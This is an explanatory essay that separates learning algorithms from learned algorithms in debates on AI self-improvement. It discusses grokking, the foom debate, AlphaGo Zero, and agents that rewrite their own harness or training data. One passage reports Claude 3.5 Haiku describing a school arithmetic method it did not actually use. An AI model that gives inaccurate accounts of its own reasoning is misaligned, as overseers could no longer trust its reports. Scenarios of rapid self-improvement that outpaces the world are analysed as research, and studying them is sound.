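# Learned Algorithms and Learning Algorithms in Arguments about AI Self-Improvement

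## The two algorithms in a trained system

Every trained AI system involves two algorithms. The *learning algorithm* is the training procedure, which people design. It uses data and computing power to produce a long list of numbers, the system's weights. The *learned algorithm* is the computation the system performs with those weights when somebody uses it. It comes out of training rather than human design, and for most systems nobody can explain in much detail how it works.

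The distinction is elementary, but people tend to lose track of it in arguments about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which are then better at the same work. "The system improves itself" can mean that the learned algorithm got better or that the learning algorithm did. These improvements cost different amounts, take different lengths of time and reach their limits at different points, so an argument that switches from one to the other can support almost any conclusion about how fast self-improvement will be.

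A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its *architecture* fixes how many weights there are and which simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, connect them. Before training, the weights are random and the outputs are noise. Training needs an *objective*, a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the score is roughly how little probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. Training also needs an *optimiser*, a rule for adjusting the weights to improve the score. The standard optimisers are versions of gradient descent, which works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the better direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. A data recipe sets which data the network is trained on and in what proportions,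 and a schedule sets things like how far the weights move at each step. All of these together make up the learning algorithm, and one execution of it is a *training run*.

*Fine-tuning* is a further, usually much shorter, training run that starts from finished weights instead of random ones. *Inference* is the use of the finished network to turn an input into an output, without changing the weights. Products usually wrap ordinary software around the network as well. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this software the *harness* and includes in it the prompts, tool definitions, memory stores and stopping rules that turn a model into an agent. The survey points out that both a person and the agent itself can open and edit the harness.

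In symbols, a training run is

θ = L(D, T)

where D is the data, T is the amount of training computation, L is the learning algorithm and θ (theta) is the set of weights that results. The learned algorithm is the function f_θ, which turns an input x into an output f_θ(x). L returns a program, while f_θ returns an answer. The notation leaves out one thing. L also starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same data and the same computation will normally end with different weights.

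### A network that adds modulo 113

A very small network shows how different L and f_θ can be. Addition modulo 113 works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 150 wraps around to 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a miniature of the architecture behind today's language models) on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. Based on the dimensions they give, the network has about 227,000 weights.

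Their learning algorithm takes a few lines to state. The optimiser was AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.001. It processed the whole training set at each of 40,000 steps. It also applied *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that weights stay large only where the objective keeps pushing them up. None of this is specific to addition, and the same algorithm could be used to train a network on multiplication or on a table of arbitrary answers.

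The learned algorithm turned out to be trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found these steps:

1. The first layer turns each input number a into a point on a circle, that is, into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It does this for five values of k at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The middle layers combine the points for a and b by the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and its counterpart for the sine. Adding numbers has become adding angles, and since angles wrap round anyway, the modulus takes care of itself.
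3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the last layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) by another identity. This equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The last layer also adds up the cosines for the five frequencies, and the candidate with the largest total is the network's answer.

With a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50 with k = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

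The evidence for this reading is strong. A weighted sum of those cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs makes the error much worse, but deleting everything except the five cuts the error by 70%.

Nobody wrote the trigonometry, and even with complete knowledge of L, the researchers had to work backwards from the weights, largely by hand, to find it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this reverse question, which circuit a trained network runs, from the forward question, why training arrives at that circuit. Researchers were still publishing on the forward question for two-layer networks in October 2026. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) answers part of it by showing that frequencies compete inside each neuron during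 training, and that the one with the largest starting size and the best-aligned starting phase wins. That paper studies a simpler network than the transformer above. If its result carries over, the transformer settled on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 because of its random start, and a second run of the same L could well settle on others.

### Addition in a language model

Unlike the modulo-113 network, which does only one thing, commercial language models can do many things, including addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how addition works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. For the prompt 36+59, the paper traces parallel routes through the network. One works at low precision, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Another handles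 only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The same table entry is also active in tasks that do not look like arithmetic, such as predicting the year in a journal citation from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

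They also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens, but the traced computation showed the same parallel routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to separate learning processes. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it had no such text to copy when learning to do arithmetic, which it learned through direct adjustment of its weights. This matters for self-improvement because running an algorithm does not give a system a description of it, and the system may fluently describe a different one. However, this is one example from one fairly old model, and the tracing method gave its users satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

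The two algorithms differ first in who writes them. People write L, lately with a lot of machine help. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, though that figure covers far more than training code. Either way, L is source code, and an engineer can open it and change a line. Nobody writes f_θ this way. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an organism, the intricate product of a simple process.

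The shorter algorithm is also easier to understand here. The toy network's L fits in a paragraph, while its f_θ is 227,000 numbers, which researchers carefully reduced to four steps and five frequencies. Such a compact description is rare. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort, and the method still captures only a fraction of the computation.

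The remaining difference is what somebody has to rerun after a change, and it matters most for what follows. A change to L does not affect existing systems. It shows up in weights only after somebody pays for and carries out a new training run. A change to f_θ takes effect the next time anyone uses the system, but it disappears when the developers next train from scratch, unless they have found a way to write it into L or D.

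### Three ways to get a better system

"Improving the AI" can therefore mean running L for longer or on more data, changing f_θ directly, or changing L. People often conflate these. The work on modular addition contains clear examples of each.

By about step 1,400, the modulo-113 network had memorised its training sums but still failed on the others. With more training, and with L and D unchanged, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to almost 100% around step 10,000, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. The trigonometric circuit built up gradually between steps 1,400 and 9,400, while the test score hardly moved, and weight decay then removed the memorised answers. More data also helps, and Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training sums, accuracy on training and unseen sums improves together, without the delay.

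Deleting the superfluous frequencies, by contrast, changed f_θ directly. It cut the error by 70% without any training, but this had little practical value because the network was already getting practically every sum right. The deletion also worked only because the trigonometric method was already in the weights. During the memorising phase, the same deletion left the error high because the network had no such method yet. Changes to the harness are similar, but they leave f_θ alone and alter what the whole system does with it. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it modifies a finished system with fairly little compute, as an edit does, but does so by running a learning algorithm again.

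Changing L can matter enormously even when the change is tiny. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler weights), the modulo-113 network never generalised. Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition with 10% of the labels deliberately corrupted, and varied only the weight-decay setting:

| Weight decay | What the trained network did |
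|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised everything, corrupted labels included, and failed on unseen sums |
| 0.0001 | Solved unseen sums and still reproduced the corrupted labels |
| 0.0005 | Solved unseen sums and dropped the corrupted labels |
| 0.001 | Never converged |

A change to the architecture can make a network learn the same algorithm faster. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, forced the internal vectors of a small transformer to a constant length and bounded its outputs. On addition modulo 113, this network generalised after about 2,400 passes through the training data, against about 54,000 for the standard design, and it learned the same Fourier method. With optimiser steps six times larger, the standard design needed 7,800 passes and the altered design, trained without weight decay, needed about 820, so the speedup fell from more than twentyfold to nine- or tenfold.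 The benefit also depends on the task. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, the standard design generalised in eight runs out of ten and the altered one in none.

The optimiser can also change which algorithm a network learns. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, compared AdamW with a newer optimiser called Muon on addition modulo 97. Muon first reached 95% accuracy on unseen sums after 1,856 steps on average and AdamW after 2,372, and the AdamW networks kept falling back below 95% until about step 4,500. AdamW produced the familiar handful of strong frequencies, while Muon's networks spread the first layer's content almost evenly across frequencies. This suggests a different learned algorithm, although Wang concedes that the measure is coarse. The finding fits older work, reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition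 in Neural Networks* (2025), in which a change of training settings gave networks different circuits for the same sums. All of these networks are tiny, so the speed-ups are not forecasts for large models. The results do show that a better L may produce the same f_θ sooner or a different f_θ, and that finding out which requires training the network and examining its internals.

How fast AI could improve itself depends heavily on which of these acts produces the improvement. Somebody can edit a harness in minutes and try many edits in a day, but the edits draw on abilities that training has already put into the weights, and further edits may eventually add little. Running L for longer takes proportionally more computation, so the available chips limit how fast it can go. A better L can improve every later run, but it produces no gains until a run finishes. People who argue for very fast self-improvement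 often combine the speed of harness edits with the open-ended gains of a better learning algorithm, and need to show that one act can provide both. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by assuming that every improvement takes the time and computation of a full training run, when some need no training.

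## Being able and being able to learn: earlier forms of the distinction

Writers on AI distinguished what a machine can do from how well it learns long before anyone trained a large neural network. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years, and proposed that they instead write a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank sheets. In the notation above, he was betting that L is short and that education would supply the rest. According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), researchers mostly tried to program the adult mind directly. Some of their programs learned from experience, but only within an area that the designers had chosen. The more general ones "learned" only when somebody reprogrammed them.

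Among later writers, Eric Drexler and François Chollet separate learning from performance, as Turing did. Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom instead separate the general design of a mind from the knowledge it has collected, a slightly different distinction that leads to different conclusions about speed.

### Learning and competence

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

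Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that definitions like Good's conflate learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even though she can't do much yet, and an expert intelligent because of what he can do, even if he now learns slowly. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories would still solve hard problems. AI developers usually separate learning from competence by training a system and then releasing it with its weights fixed.

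This is very nearly the distinction between L and f_θ. The main difference is that a child carries her ability to learn around with her, whereas L normally stays in the developer's code and data centres. Someone who copies a model's weights gets its competence but not the procedure that produced it.

Good's argument is about competence, and a narrower form of it survives Drexler's objection. A system that is better than people at designing AI systems could write a better L, which would improve its successors but not the system itself. Drexler's distinction leaves open how fast AI would improve. He thought that automating AI research could well produce accelerating improvement, but that the feedback loop could consist of many separate systems, each doing part of the research without altering itself.

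Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, turned a similar distinction into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In his formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which then does the task, much as L returns f_θ. Without its weightings and averages, the score for one task is roughly

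difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Priors are the task-relevant information the system has before it starts, and experience is the information it gains from practice. The numerator measures how far the test goes beyond the practice. A learner that reaches the same skill from half the information therefore scores twice as high.

Counting priors against a system addresses a problem that sceptics about self-improvement had raised earlier. Hall reports their argument that the faster a system learns, the stronger its built-in assumptions must be and the narrower the range of things it can learn well. Yildirim's altered transformer is a small example, since it learned modular addition quickly but failed on permutations. An L that is better for one task may not be better in general, so anyone who claims that learning has sped up should say over what range of tasks.

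Chollet's measure counts information but not computation or time, though he says another measure could include both. It therefore differs from *training efficiency*, which is how little computation L needs to reach a given capability. Suppose a new L needs a tenth of the data but a hundred times the computation per example. It would score much better on Chollet's measure, but training would take ten times as long on the same chips. So a system could become more intelligent in his sense without self-improvement going any faster.

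### Architecture and content

In late 2008 Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they called "foom". Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much of the dispute was about "architecture", by which they meant a mind's general design, including how it thinks and learns about any topic, which is broader than the architecture of a neural network. "Content", by contrast, is roughly what the mind has accumulated about particular things.

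Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, describes the fast scenario that he rejects. A research team discovers a powerful insight into thinking in general and builds an AI around it. The AI finds further insights faster than all the other teams combined and restructures itself to use them. Eventually it learns so well that it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world put together in a few weeks.

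Even here the AI needs an enormous amount of content. The claim is that a good enough architecture would collect it in weeks. So Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a few design insights can do, and how long a better learner would then need to learn everything else.

Hanson thought such powerful insights were rare. He argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that something as broad as intelligence should need especially many of them. He also pointed to Eurisko, a self-improving program from the 1980s whose architecture Yudkowsky particularly respected. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge handwritten store of common sense. Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might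 have too little content or the wrong kind.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting large insights. One was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Another was that people who do well at one mental task also tend to do well at others, which suggests a common factor that a designer could improve. A third was that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning that a better design might avoid. Hanson replied that the common factor could be something as ordinary as overall brain chemistry, and that people may make these mistakes because they trade accuracy for speed, in which case cheaper computing would reduce the mistakes without any new design. These arguments don't settle much either way, because they all draw on human minds and past inventions, and the question was about software that nobody had written.

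Hanson's distinction between architecture and content only partly matches the one between L and f_θ. Yudkowsky asked him whether a human baby is a case of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson answered that a baby also inherits a lot of information about which patterns to expect. By content he meant anything within the architecture that helps to focus attention well, not just facts like the capital of France. In a trained network, some of that content is in L, because engineers choose a network design and a data recipe that suit the problem, and the rest is in the weights. Conversely, a general method, such as the modulo-113 network's trigonometry, can be in the weights without being in L.

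Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some priors from the start, though substantially fewer than a baby has. Hanson said these wouldn't get it very far, and that its builders would have to find a way to pass on large parts of what humanity already knows. By this point they were partly arguing about how much content people have to supply and how much a system can work out for itself.

They also disagreed about whether AI projects could share content. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible forms, so a new project would find it easier to start from standard examples and repeat the learning. Hanson expected commercial projects to settle on common standards, as software companies do. The weights θ work only in a network with the right design, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. But projects can easily share the data D, and if most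 of the valuable content is there, other projects can still catch up by training on it, and a better learning algorithm L gives its owner a lead only until they learn how it works or find something as good.

Bostrom, a philosopher, made room for both views in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is only linear.

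Bostrom considered recalcitrance separately for algorithms, content and hardware. Algorithms might be easy to improve if just one key insight was missing. Hardware might be easy if a project could buy more of it. Content might be easy because people have already written so much down, so a system that had just become able to read well could rapidly take in a large part of the Internet. This is an important addition to Hanson's argument, because humanity took a very long time to accumulate its knowledge, but a system that only has to absorb it may not need long. A system gets the full benefit only once, though. Developers have since trained language models on much of the Internet's text, so a project that starts from one of those models can't expect the same jump.

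If "algorithms" means learning algorithms, Bostrom's three categories closely match the inputs to a training run, θ = L(D, T), with content as D and hardware as the source of T. Better hardware also makes finished systems run faster. The categories fit the inside of a finished network much less well. In ordinary software, the algorithm and the database are usually in separate files, but a trained network has both in the same weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku's memorised table of last digits looks like content but serves as a step in addition, so it is hard to say whether improving the table would count as improving an algorithm or adding knowledge.

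### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced a program that seemed to bear directly on the argument. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had relied heavily on millions of moves by human experts at the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero had the rules but no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, trained it by a procedure that, in outline, repeats five steps:

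1. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays complete games against itself in this way.
4. The optimiser adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual results.
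5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

AlphaGo Zero's first games consisted of random moves. After a few days and about five million games, it was superhuman, and Silver and colleagues report that it won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the earlier version that had defeated a champion. Google DeepMind (2017) gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points predicts about three wins in four. AlphaGo Lee rated about 3,700, and a later version, Master, about 4,800. In a longer run of 40 days with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero reached over 5,000.

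Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. Over centuries, people had built up opening sequences, tactics and ways of teaching Go to children. DeepMind discarded all of it and got a stronger player. Hanson had expected AI to need many specialised parts from many companies, but here a single laboratory had pulled ahead with something simpler than its previous program. Yudkowsky also emphasised that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improvement. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system, where a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

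His argument contains two speeds. People took two years to improve L, which included replacing two networks with one and dropping the human games. One run of the finished L took three days. A fast run helps anyone trying to improve L because they can test more ideas, but they still have to work out what to try next. For fast self-improvement, the two years would have to shrink as well, and AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence about whether they would, because DeepMind's researchers did the redesigning.

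AlphaGo Zero's training run did contain a feedback loop, though. In ordinary training D is fixed in advance, but here each version of f_θ helped produce the games that trained the next, so better play led to better data. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, borrows Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimisation" for a system in which one component optimises another. AlphaGo Zero almost fits this description. The network contributed to its own training by guiding the search, but the optimiser, the network design and the rules for updating the weights stayed the same from the first game to the five-millionth. The program therefore got much better at Go but no better at designing ways to learn it.

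The run also looks less quick by Chollet's standard. Five million games in three days is about 19 games a second. Somebody who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, so AlphaGo Zero needed about 27 lifetimes of experience. Yudkowsky mentions that the program uses only four of Google's TPU chips, but it needs those to play, and training it took far more hardware. It learned in so few days because it could play games very quickly and in parallel, not because it learned much from each one. A system that has to learn from slow experiments in the physical world may not be able to do this.

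Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed only that a few such tools wouldn't be enough for broad intelligence, not that nobody would find another. After earlier progress in Go, he had argued in *How Different AGI Software* that a Go program is like one product of one firm. He thought a general AI would be more like a nation. A single innovation can transform a washing machine, but a nation's economy depends on so many activities that no one innovation makes nearly as much difference. He had asked for a dataset of software projects in which some class of AI programs showed unusually large and general gains, as evidence that would change his mind.

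This answer is reasonable for the trained Go player, but it understates what the learning algorithm can do. Silver and colleagues (2018) used a generalised version of the procedure, called AlphaZero, to train strong programs for chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. Each game needed its own training run and weights, so each learned algorithm f_θ is narrow, and the one for Go can't play chess. The learning algorithm L is fairly general, since it works for all three games. Even so, all three are board games with exact rules and a clear winner, and an economy includes a far wider range of tasks.

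Yudkowsky overstates his case in a different way when he treats the success as a victory of architecture over accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's builders discarded human knowledge of Go, but the finished program still relied on knowledge. Google DeepMind describes it as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days, along with some that was new. The run shows that a short L can generate its own content where practice is easy and the rules determine the winner, but not that a good architecture can do without content or get it as easily elsewhere.

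Language models are a harder case for both men. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI, in which a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. Their abilities were also much broader than a Go program's, so Hanson can't dismiss them as easily. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is the kind of inheritance Hanson said an AI would need. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that L could be short, and Hanson that a broad f_θ would need a lot of content from people.

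Go also provides a clear example of someone improving L afterwards. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the robotics researcher Eric Jang credits KataGo, an open-source project by David Wu, with a 40-fold reduction in the computation needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch. On the same hardware, that would shorten a 40-day run to about a day. This doesn't mean the resulting player is 40 times better, and Jang isn't certain that it is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. Wu's paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), attributes much of the gain to general techniques and some of it to techniques specific to Go. KataGo thus restored a little of the human knowledge that DeepMind had removed, this time in L, where it reduced the computation needed for learning.

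Wu did this work about two years after AlphaGo Zero, which could not have done it for him because even superhuman skill at Go includes no skill at designing training procedures. By contrast, a model that can write training code and run experiments can do some of the work of improving L.

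## Improving a trained system without changing how it was trained

Wu reduced the compute needed to train KataGo by changing L. People can also improve a finished model without changing L. They can edit its weights, reduce the compute it needs to run, let it compute for longer on each answer, improve its harness, or train it further on its own best outputs. These changes take effect within seconds to weeks and don't require repeating the original training run.

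### Editing and compressing the weights

The most direct way to change f_θ is to overwrite some of the numbers in θ. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) cites several methods that try to locate the weights behind an individual fact and alter them. Such an edit takes effect from the next query and takes very little computation compared with training. However, the editor must already know the right answer and find where the network stores the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its table of last digits for both addition and journal citations, so an edit meant for one task could disturb the other. A broad skill such as designing good experiments probably depends on far too many weights for anyone to improve it this way.

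Compression reduces the resources needed to run the network while keeping its behaviour roughly the same. One method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. Another, distillation, trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Distillation needs a training run, though usually a much smaller one than the teacher's, and the student normally performs somewhat worse. Both methods raise *runtime efficiency*, meaning that a trained system needs less computation for a given piece of work.

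Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, conservatively estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running models by a factor of about three each year, and better hardware by about 1.5. At a combined factor of four a year, a computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the estimate, partly because sellers compete. These figures probably include gains from newly trained models, so they overstate the gains available for a single existing model.

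Reducing the computation needed to run a model matters for self-improvement because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips. If each copy needs a quarter of the computation, the company can run four times as many. But no copy can do anything the original couldn't, unless the company uses the saved computation to let each one work for longer.

### More computation per answer

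A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, revise a draft, or make many separate attempts. How much the extra attempts help depends on whether anything can pick out the right one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, and a reliable checker recognises success, then k attempts solve the problem with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 20%, ten attempts give 89%. With p = 0.1%, ten attempts give only 1%.

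If there is no checker, developers often sample several answers and take the most frequent one. This removes occasional slips, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to be chosen. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of 34 ways to spend extra computation. The best gained 7.1 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used about 20 times as much computation. Taking the most frequent answer stopped helping early.

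Asking a model to criticise its own answer has a similar problem. The same survey cites an influential finding by Huang and others that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying can make the answers worse. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' revisions of their own text usually stop helping after a few rounds.

Using extra computation to answer a question can improve a trained system's results immediately. Snell and others, whom Chen and colleagues also cite, found that this can help more than using the same computation for a larger model. But the extra computation must be repeated for every answer, and the improvement doesn't last beyond the task.

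### A coding agent that rewrites its own harness

A change to the harness lasts. In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite its own harness while the weights of the model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. They measured its progress mainly on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix reported problems in real software projects. The first agent had only two tools, a command line and an editor that could view or overwrite whole files. The experiment then repeated these steps:

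1. The program picks a "parent" from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record on a failed task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and a further 140 if it is among the best.
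5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. Its editor could show selected lines and replace specific text. It also made several attempts at each task and used another model call to choose among them, so some of the gain came from more computation per answer.

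Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the procedure, and repeated the comparison on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full procedure | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far modifies itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
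| Only the latest agent modifies itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the agent writing the modifications never improved, but the score still rose by 19 points. So nearly two thirds of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench did not require recursion. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents make better modifications. Further evidence is that 51% of the new agents in the full procedure could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote every change.

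But this evidence is fairly thin. The full procedure took about two weeks and $22,000 on SWE-bench, and each main comparison run cost about $10,000. The repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues report are on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Those scores come from the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%.

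Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) argues for measuring separately how well a model writes harness changes and how much it gains from them, because a benchmark score mixes the two. The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists some other agents that can also edit their improvement procedure.

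### Whether harness gains hold up

Later systems have higher reported scores. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of its own score. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives the machine's score as 56.7% on a 60-task SWE-bench subset, and that of a 2026 system by Liu and others as 78.3%. These systems ran on different models, so the higher scores don't show that the methods for rewriting harnesses improved.

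The most encouraging result comes from *Self-Harness* (2026), which tested three models on three benchmarks. Scores rose in all nine combinations, both on the tasks used to propose the edits and on held-out tasks. In the best case, GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld. However, the procedure rejected edits that lowered scores on either set, so the held-out tasks seem to have influenced which edits were kept and aren't a fully independent test.

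Other studies found that much of the gain does not come from a better harness. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates real improvement from the effects of extra computation and *overfitting*, which here means adapting to the particular tasks used in the search. In many settings, these two factors explained a large share of the gain, and in four settings the rewritten harness did worse than the original on new tasks. Real improvement was clearer on SWE-bench, which counts in favour of the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a rewritten harness with the old one given the same extra computation. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) reports that this comparison showed automatic rewriting may do no better.

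The gains also tend to shrink as tasks become less similar to the ones used for the improvement. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent's harness went through four rounds of rewriting on three research tasks about optimising computer systems. The average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks, by 0.06 on related ones, and by 0.03 when the researchers put a different model in the harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

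The size of the gain also depends on the starting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a deliberately bare agent, which left many easy improvements. *AutoSaddler* (2026) started from existing agents and gained less, going from 53% to 62% on one benchmark and from 40% to 50% on another. Those are still useful gains for a change that needs no training, but a developer whose harness is already good is unlikely to gain 30 points.

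Models can also be poor at writing the instructions that go into a harness. On a benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, instruction documents written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

### A model that writes its own training data

Instead of the harness, SEAL, the system that Zweiger and colleagues built, changes the weights. In their main experiment, the model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and the task was to remember what it had read. The procedure works like this:

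1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which here is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. A fixed fine-tuning procedure trains a copy of the model on the passage and the statements.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. An outer loop compares five self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

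Zweiger and colleagues ran the outer loop for two rounds of 50 passages each. They then tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or with 200 in a single fine-tuning run:

| Fine-tuning data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
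| Passage and the model's statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone had almost no effect. Restating it in the model's own words helped, and learning which restatements work helped further. With one passage, the small model's data became about as useful as data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But the facts came from the passages, and self-edits were judged using reference answers. SEAL therefore shows a model getting better at absorbing outside information rather than producing knowledge without a source.

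A second experiment used an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Each self-edit specified how to make extra training examples from the ones in the puzzle, for instance by rotating them, and settings such as the learning rate. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each. After the outer loop, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before it. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people solved them all.

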